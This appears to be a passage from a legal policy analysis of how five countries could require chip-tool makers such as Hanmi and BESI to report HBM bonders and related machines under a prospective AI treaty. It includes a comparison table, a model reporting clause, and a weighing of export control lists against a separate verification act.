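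Japan's constitution requires the country to observe its treaties faithfully. But Article 31, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012), allows criminal penalties only under a procedure established by law, and Article 73 bars the Cabinet from putting penalties in an order unless a statute authorises them. If the duty to report appeared only in the treaty, Japan could not fine a toolmaker such as Disco for ignoring it.

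Treaties have the force of domestic law in Korea. The Foreign Ministry's *Treaty Making by the ROK* sets out the steps for concluding one. The Ministry of Government Legislation reviews the text and decides whether the National Assembly must consent. The treaty then goes to the State Council and the president, then to the Assembly if necessary, and is finally published in the official gazette. An AI treaty would need the Assembly's consent, because the constitution requires it for treaties that restrict sovereignty or relate to legislative matters.

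A precise treaty clause might therefore bind Hanmi without a separate act, but MOTIR could not count on it. Heikal (2025) finds that Korean courts apply treaties inconsistently, depending partly on how clear a provision is and whether legislation supports it. The Assembly would have to set the penalty in any case, because Article 12 of the constitution allows punishment only under an act (Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987)).

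The Dutch constitution gives treaties the strongest direct effect of the five. Treaty provisions that can bind everyone do so once the government publishes them, and they override conflicting statutes. The Dutch reply to the same Council of Europe questionnaire, dated September 2026, describes how parliament approves a treaty. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, gives its opinion first. Parliament then approves the treaty tacitly unless a fifth of the members of either chamber ask for a vote within 30 days. The government doesn't use tacit approval for a treaty that needs implementing legislation, so both chambers would have to pass an act approving an AI treaty. They could consider the reporting law at the same time.

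Article 50 of Austria's constitution, in JUSLINE's *Art. 50 B-VG*, lets the National Council decide, when it approves a treaty, how far parliament must carry it out by passing laws. Courts and officials cannot directly apply any part that the Council reserves for legislation, however precise that part is. In July 2024, the Council approved a treaty and ordered in a second resolution that laws implement it. It approved the protocols to the Alpine Convention without such an order, so lawyers presume that the protocols apply directly, according to the Alpine Convention's *Austria*.

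Without a reservation, an Austrian court would ask whether the treaty was precise enough to apply directly. Stöger (2023), in *Landesbericht Österreich*, explains that most treaties are not, because the constitution requires a clear legal basis for official action. A treaty also can't be applied directly if it's unclear which authority is responsible for it. If a clause didn't identify which Austrian ministry should receive EV Group's reports, a court could refuse to apply it directly for that reason alone.

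### What the law must contain

The table sorts the provisions a working scheme needs by the legal step each one requires:

- **Now:** officials can already do it under existing rules.
- **Order:** a minister or cabinet could do it by order, regulation or public notice once the country had joined the treaty.
- **Act:** parliament would have to legislate.

| Provision | Japan | Korea | Singapore | Netherlands | Austria |
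|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools for export reports | Order | Order | Order | Order | Order |
| Standing duty to report exports | Order | Order | Now | Order | Order |
| Standing duty to report home sales of machines built in the country | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| List of tools installed before the treaty | Now for some exports; otherwise act | Now for some sensitive lines; otherwise act | Order for imports and exports; otherwise act | Now for recent exports; otherwise act | Now for some exports; otherwise act |
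| Standing duty to report service visits | Order for visits abroad; otherwise act | Order for visits abroad; otherwise act | Order arguable for imports and exports; otherwise act | Act | Order for parts and manuals sent outside the EU; otherwise act |
| Standing duty to obtain foreign subsidiaries' records | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Inspection of exporters by national officials | Now | Order | Act | Now | Now |
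| Entry to plants for treaty inspectors | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Sending full records to the treaty body | Act | Act, unless the treaty is precise enough | Act | Act, unless the treaty is precise enough | Now for some permit data; otherwise act |
| Officials' duty to protect secrets | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| Penalties large enough to matter | Now for exporters; otherwise act | Order for exporters; otherwise act | Now for importers and exporters; otherwise act | Now for exporters; otherwise act | Order for exporters; otherwise act |

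Austria could issue the orders listed here only if section 4 of the Foreign Trade Act covers the new treaty, and a Dutch order would need a public-security reason. Existing secrecy rules bind only national officials, so the treaty would have to set secrecy rules for the treaty body's own staff.

Imported machines are easier to cover than domestically built ones. Article 52 of Japan's trade act (Japanese Law Translation) lets the government require approval for imports when a treaty makes this necessary. METI could therefore register a BESI or Hanmi bonder bound for a Japanese memory plant, but not a Japanese-built Disco grinder at the same plant. Singapore and Austria could also register imports by regulation.

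Governments would have to update the list of tools often. The Netherlands doesn't require parliamentary approval for changes to an annex of a treaty that parliament has already approved. Austria doesn't require it either if the treaty provides for simplified amendment, unless the National Council has reserved the right to approve changes. Japan's Cabinet could probably accept a new annex without the Diet's approval, since it can conclude agreements that stay within the treaties and laws the Diet has already approved.

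Korea might be slower, because it amends treaties through the same steps it uses for new ones. The drafters could reduce the problem by describing the tools broadly in the treaty, for example as machines that stack memory chips, and letting each government name the models. Governments might then produce different lists, so the treaty body would need a way to settle disagreements.

### The hardest gap in each country

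**Japan** has no suitable law that it could amend to cover machines that Disco builds and sells at home. The Diet would have to change the basic purpose of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act before the act could cover a domestic sale, such as one from Kure to Higashihiroshima. A separate act would be simpler, as it was for chemical weapons.

Repairs abroad are less of a problem for Japan. Article 5 of the trade act also applies to what a Japanese company's employees do abroad in connection with the company's business. If METI used the act's treaty clause to require permission for specified repairs, the requirement could therefore cover a Disco engineer working in Taiwan, but Article 5 would not extend it to an engineer employed by Disco's Taiwanese subsidiary.

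**Korea** would have to change its reporting and secrecy laws together. Its memory plants probably hold more of the relevant bonders than those of the other four countries, so a treaty body would especially want their records. A law making Hanmi report every bonder at SK Hynix would help the treaty body little if MOTIR had to keep the reports to itself. The National Assembly would need to name the fields that MOTIR could send abroad, such as the serial number, site and date. It should expressly exclude process settings, which the industrial technology protection act may cover. SK Hynix would probably resist sharing even these few fields, because the records would reveal roughly how much memory each plant could stack.

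For **Singapore**, the hardest records to obtain would be those of ASMPT's foreign factories. A new act would have to place the duty to report on the Cayman parent, not the Singapore manufacturer, and state clearly that the duty covers records kept abroad. Without that statement, Singapore's courts might read the duty as applying only within Singapore, because they presume that Parliament means to respect international law and other countries' sovereignty.

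**The Netherlands** has a similar gap, but it is easier to close because BESI's parent company is Dutch, and a new law could require it to collect records from the subsidiaries it controls. The law would need an exception for records that China or another country forbids the subsidiaries to hand over, but BESI should still have to report which records are missing and why.

**Austria** would have to regulate domestic sales to Villach and sales to Dresden in Germany, which its trade act treats as ordinary commerce. Parliament could cover both by requiring the same short report for every sale. The drafters would have to check whether the federal government has the constitutional power to keep a register of these reports. If its existing power over industry isn't enough, the law would need a constitutional provision, as Austria's nuclear safeguards law did.

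### A model reporting clause

A clause like this could go into an act in any of the five countries:

> (1) This clause applies to a company that makes listed tools, or controls a company that does, if its registered office or head office is in this country. (2) Within 30 days after each quarter, the company must report every listed tool that it or a company it controls exported, sold, installed or serviced during the quarter, at home or abroad. (3) Within 90 days after this clause takes effect, the company must also report every listed tool that it or a company it controls has ever supplied, except tools it knows the owner has scrapped. (4) Each report must give the tool's serial number, model, owner and site, and the date the company last confirmed the site. The company must state which of these facts it does not know. (5) The company must obtain the necessary records from companies it controls,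 unless local law forbids this. (6) A contract does not excuse a company from reporting. The ministry may send the reports to the treaty body.

The first paragraph covers parent companies because ASMPT's Cayman parent makes no bonders itself. The act would still need separate rules on inspections, penalties and the treaty body's use of the reports.

Suppose Korea's version took effect on January 1, 2028, and Hanmi had delivered a thermocompression bonder to a memory plant in Cheongju in May 2021, when nobody had to report it. Under the third paragraph, Hanmi would have to include the machine in a list due by March 31, 2028. Hanmi's sales file gives the original building, but its service log shows that an engineer replaced a heating head on the machine in a different building in August 2027. Hanmi would report the second building and give August 2027 as the date it last confirmed the site.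 If the engineer returned in May 2028, Hanmi would have to report that visit by July 30.

Hanmi might object that the law is retroactive. Article 13 of the Korean constitution forbids prosecuting people for acts that were not crimes at the time, and using retroactive legislation to take away property rights. The clause does neither, because it would not penalise Hanmi for the 2021 sale or for failing to report it then, and SK Hynix would keep its machine. Hanmi would break the law only if it failed to file the list in 2028. The clause does use a past sale to decide who must report, but that is much easier to defend than punishing the sale.

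Missing records would be a bigger problem. Korea's five-year rule for permit records would not cover a domestic sale. If Hanmi had lawfully discarded its 2021 sales file, it could truthfully say it did not know the site. Governments should therefore require toolmakers to preserve their records as early as possible, ideally before the treaty takes effect, so that companies cannot lawfully discard them while parliament debates the bill.

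If the plant had instead resold the bonder in 2025 and Hanmi had never serviced it, the list would show the Cheongju address with a confirmation date of May 2021, and only the plant could identify the buyer. The act should therefore require owners to report when they sell, move or scrap a listed tool.

### Control lists or a separate verification act?

Governments could add the tools to their control lists and make reporting a condition of permits, or they could pass a separate verification act based on the model clause.

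The best argument for control lists is speed. All five governments could use existing procedures, and the Dutch example shows that a new list can take effect within days of being signed, whereas the chemical-weapons laws took years.

Control lists would be especially useful if the parties wanted to apply an AI treaty before ratifying it. Japan allows this only within existing laws and budgets. The Netherlands allows it only in exceptional circumstances and only if the provisions don't conflict with national law. Austria normally waits until parliament has approved the treaty, according to a 2012 statement published by the United Nations. A new duty to report domestic sales would therefore probably have to wait for ratification, but export reporting could begin earlier in some countries.

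Even then, a treaty that Japan was only applying provisionally might not count as one it "has concluded". METI could instead rely on the trade act's separate ground of international peace efforts.

Permits would also give officials strong leverage, since a toolmaker that fails to file a report may lose its next permit. Courts are used to governments restricting exports for security reasons. Requiring permits only for a narrow list of HBM bonders, with bulk permits for established customers, would not affect most chip-making equipment.

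But export permits delay ordinary trade because a company must get one before it ships. If a list covered Disco's saws, a plant making chips for cars might have to wait for a saw that had nothing to do with AI. Customers might also switch to toolmakers in countries that had not listed the same machines. Export permits would not cover domestic sales, such as Hanmi's to SK Hynix.

A verification act would cover those sales and would not delay shipments, because companies would report afterwards. It would add paperwork, especially for service visits, but toolmakers already need to know which machine an engineer repaired and whom to bill. Parliament could limit the paperwork by starting with bonders and adding grinders and saws only if the treaty body needed reports on them.

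The act would also be easier to defend in court. If parliament expressly made treaty verification the purpose of the reports, BESI could no longer argue that the minister was misusing a power meant for export control. Korea's constitution would still require the restriction to be necessary for national security, public order or public welfare. A duty to report serial numbers and addresses would probably pass that test more easily than a duty to hand over complete repair logs. Singapore's courts could review the act against the constitution, but they presume that statutes are valid, and challengers have found this hard to rebut. Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the constitution, but they could review this one against EU law.

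A reporting act could take less time than the chemical-weapons laws did. In every country except Singapore, parliament would have to vote on the treaty anyway, so the government could submit the reporting bill at the same time. A Korean act normally takes effect 20 days after promulgation. Drafting the bill and reaching agreement with the chipmakers would take much longer, but ministries could start both during the treaty negotiations.

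The verification act is the better permanent route for a treaty meant to find hidden packaging plants because it covers domestic sales and older machines. Control lists would work best as a temporary measure. They could start producing export records while parliaments considered the act. Governments could then drop the permit requirement for any tool they had listed only to collect data.
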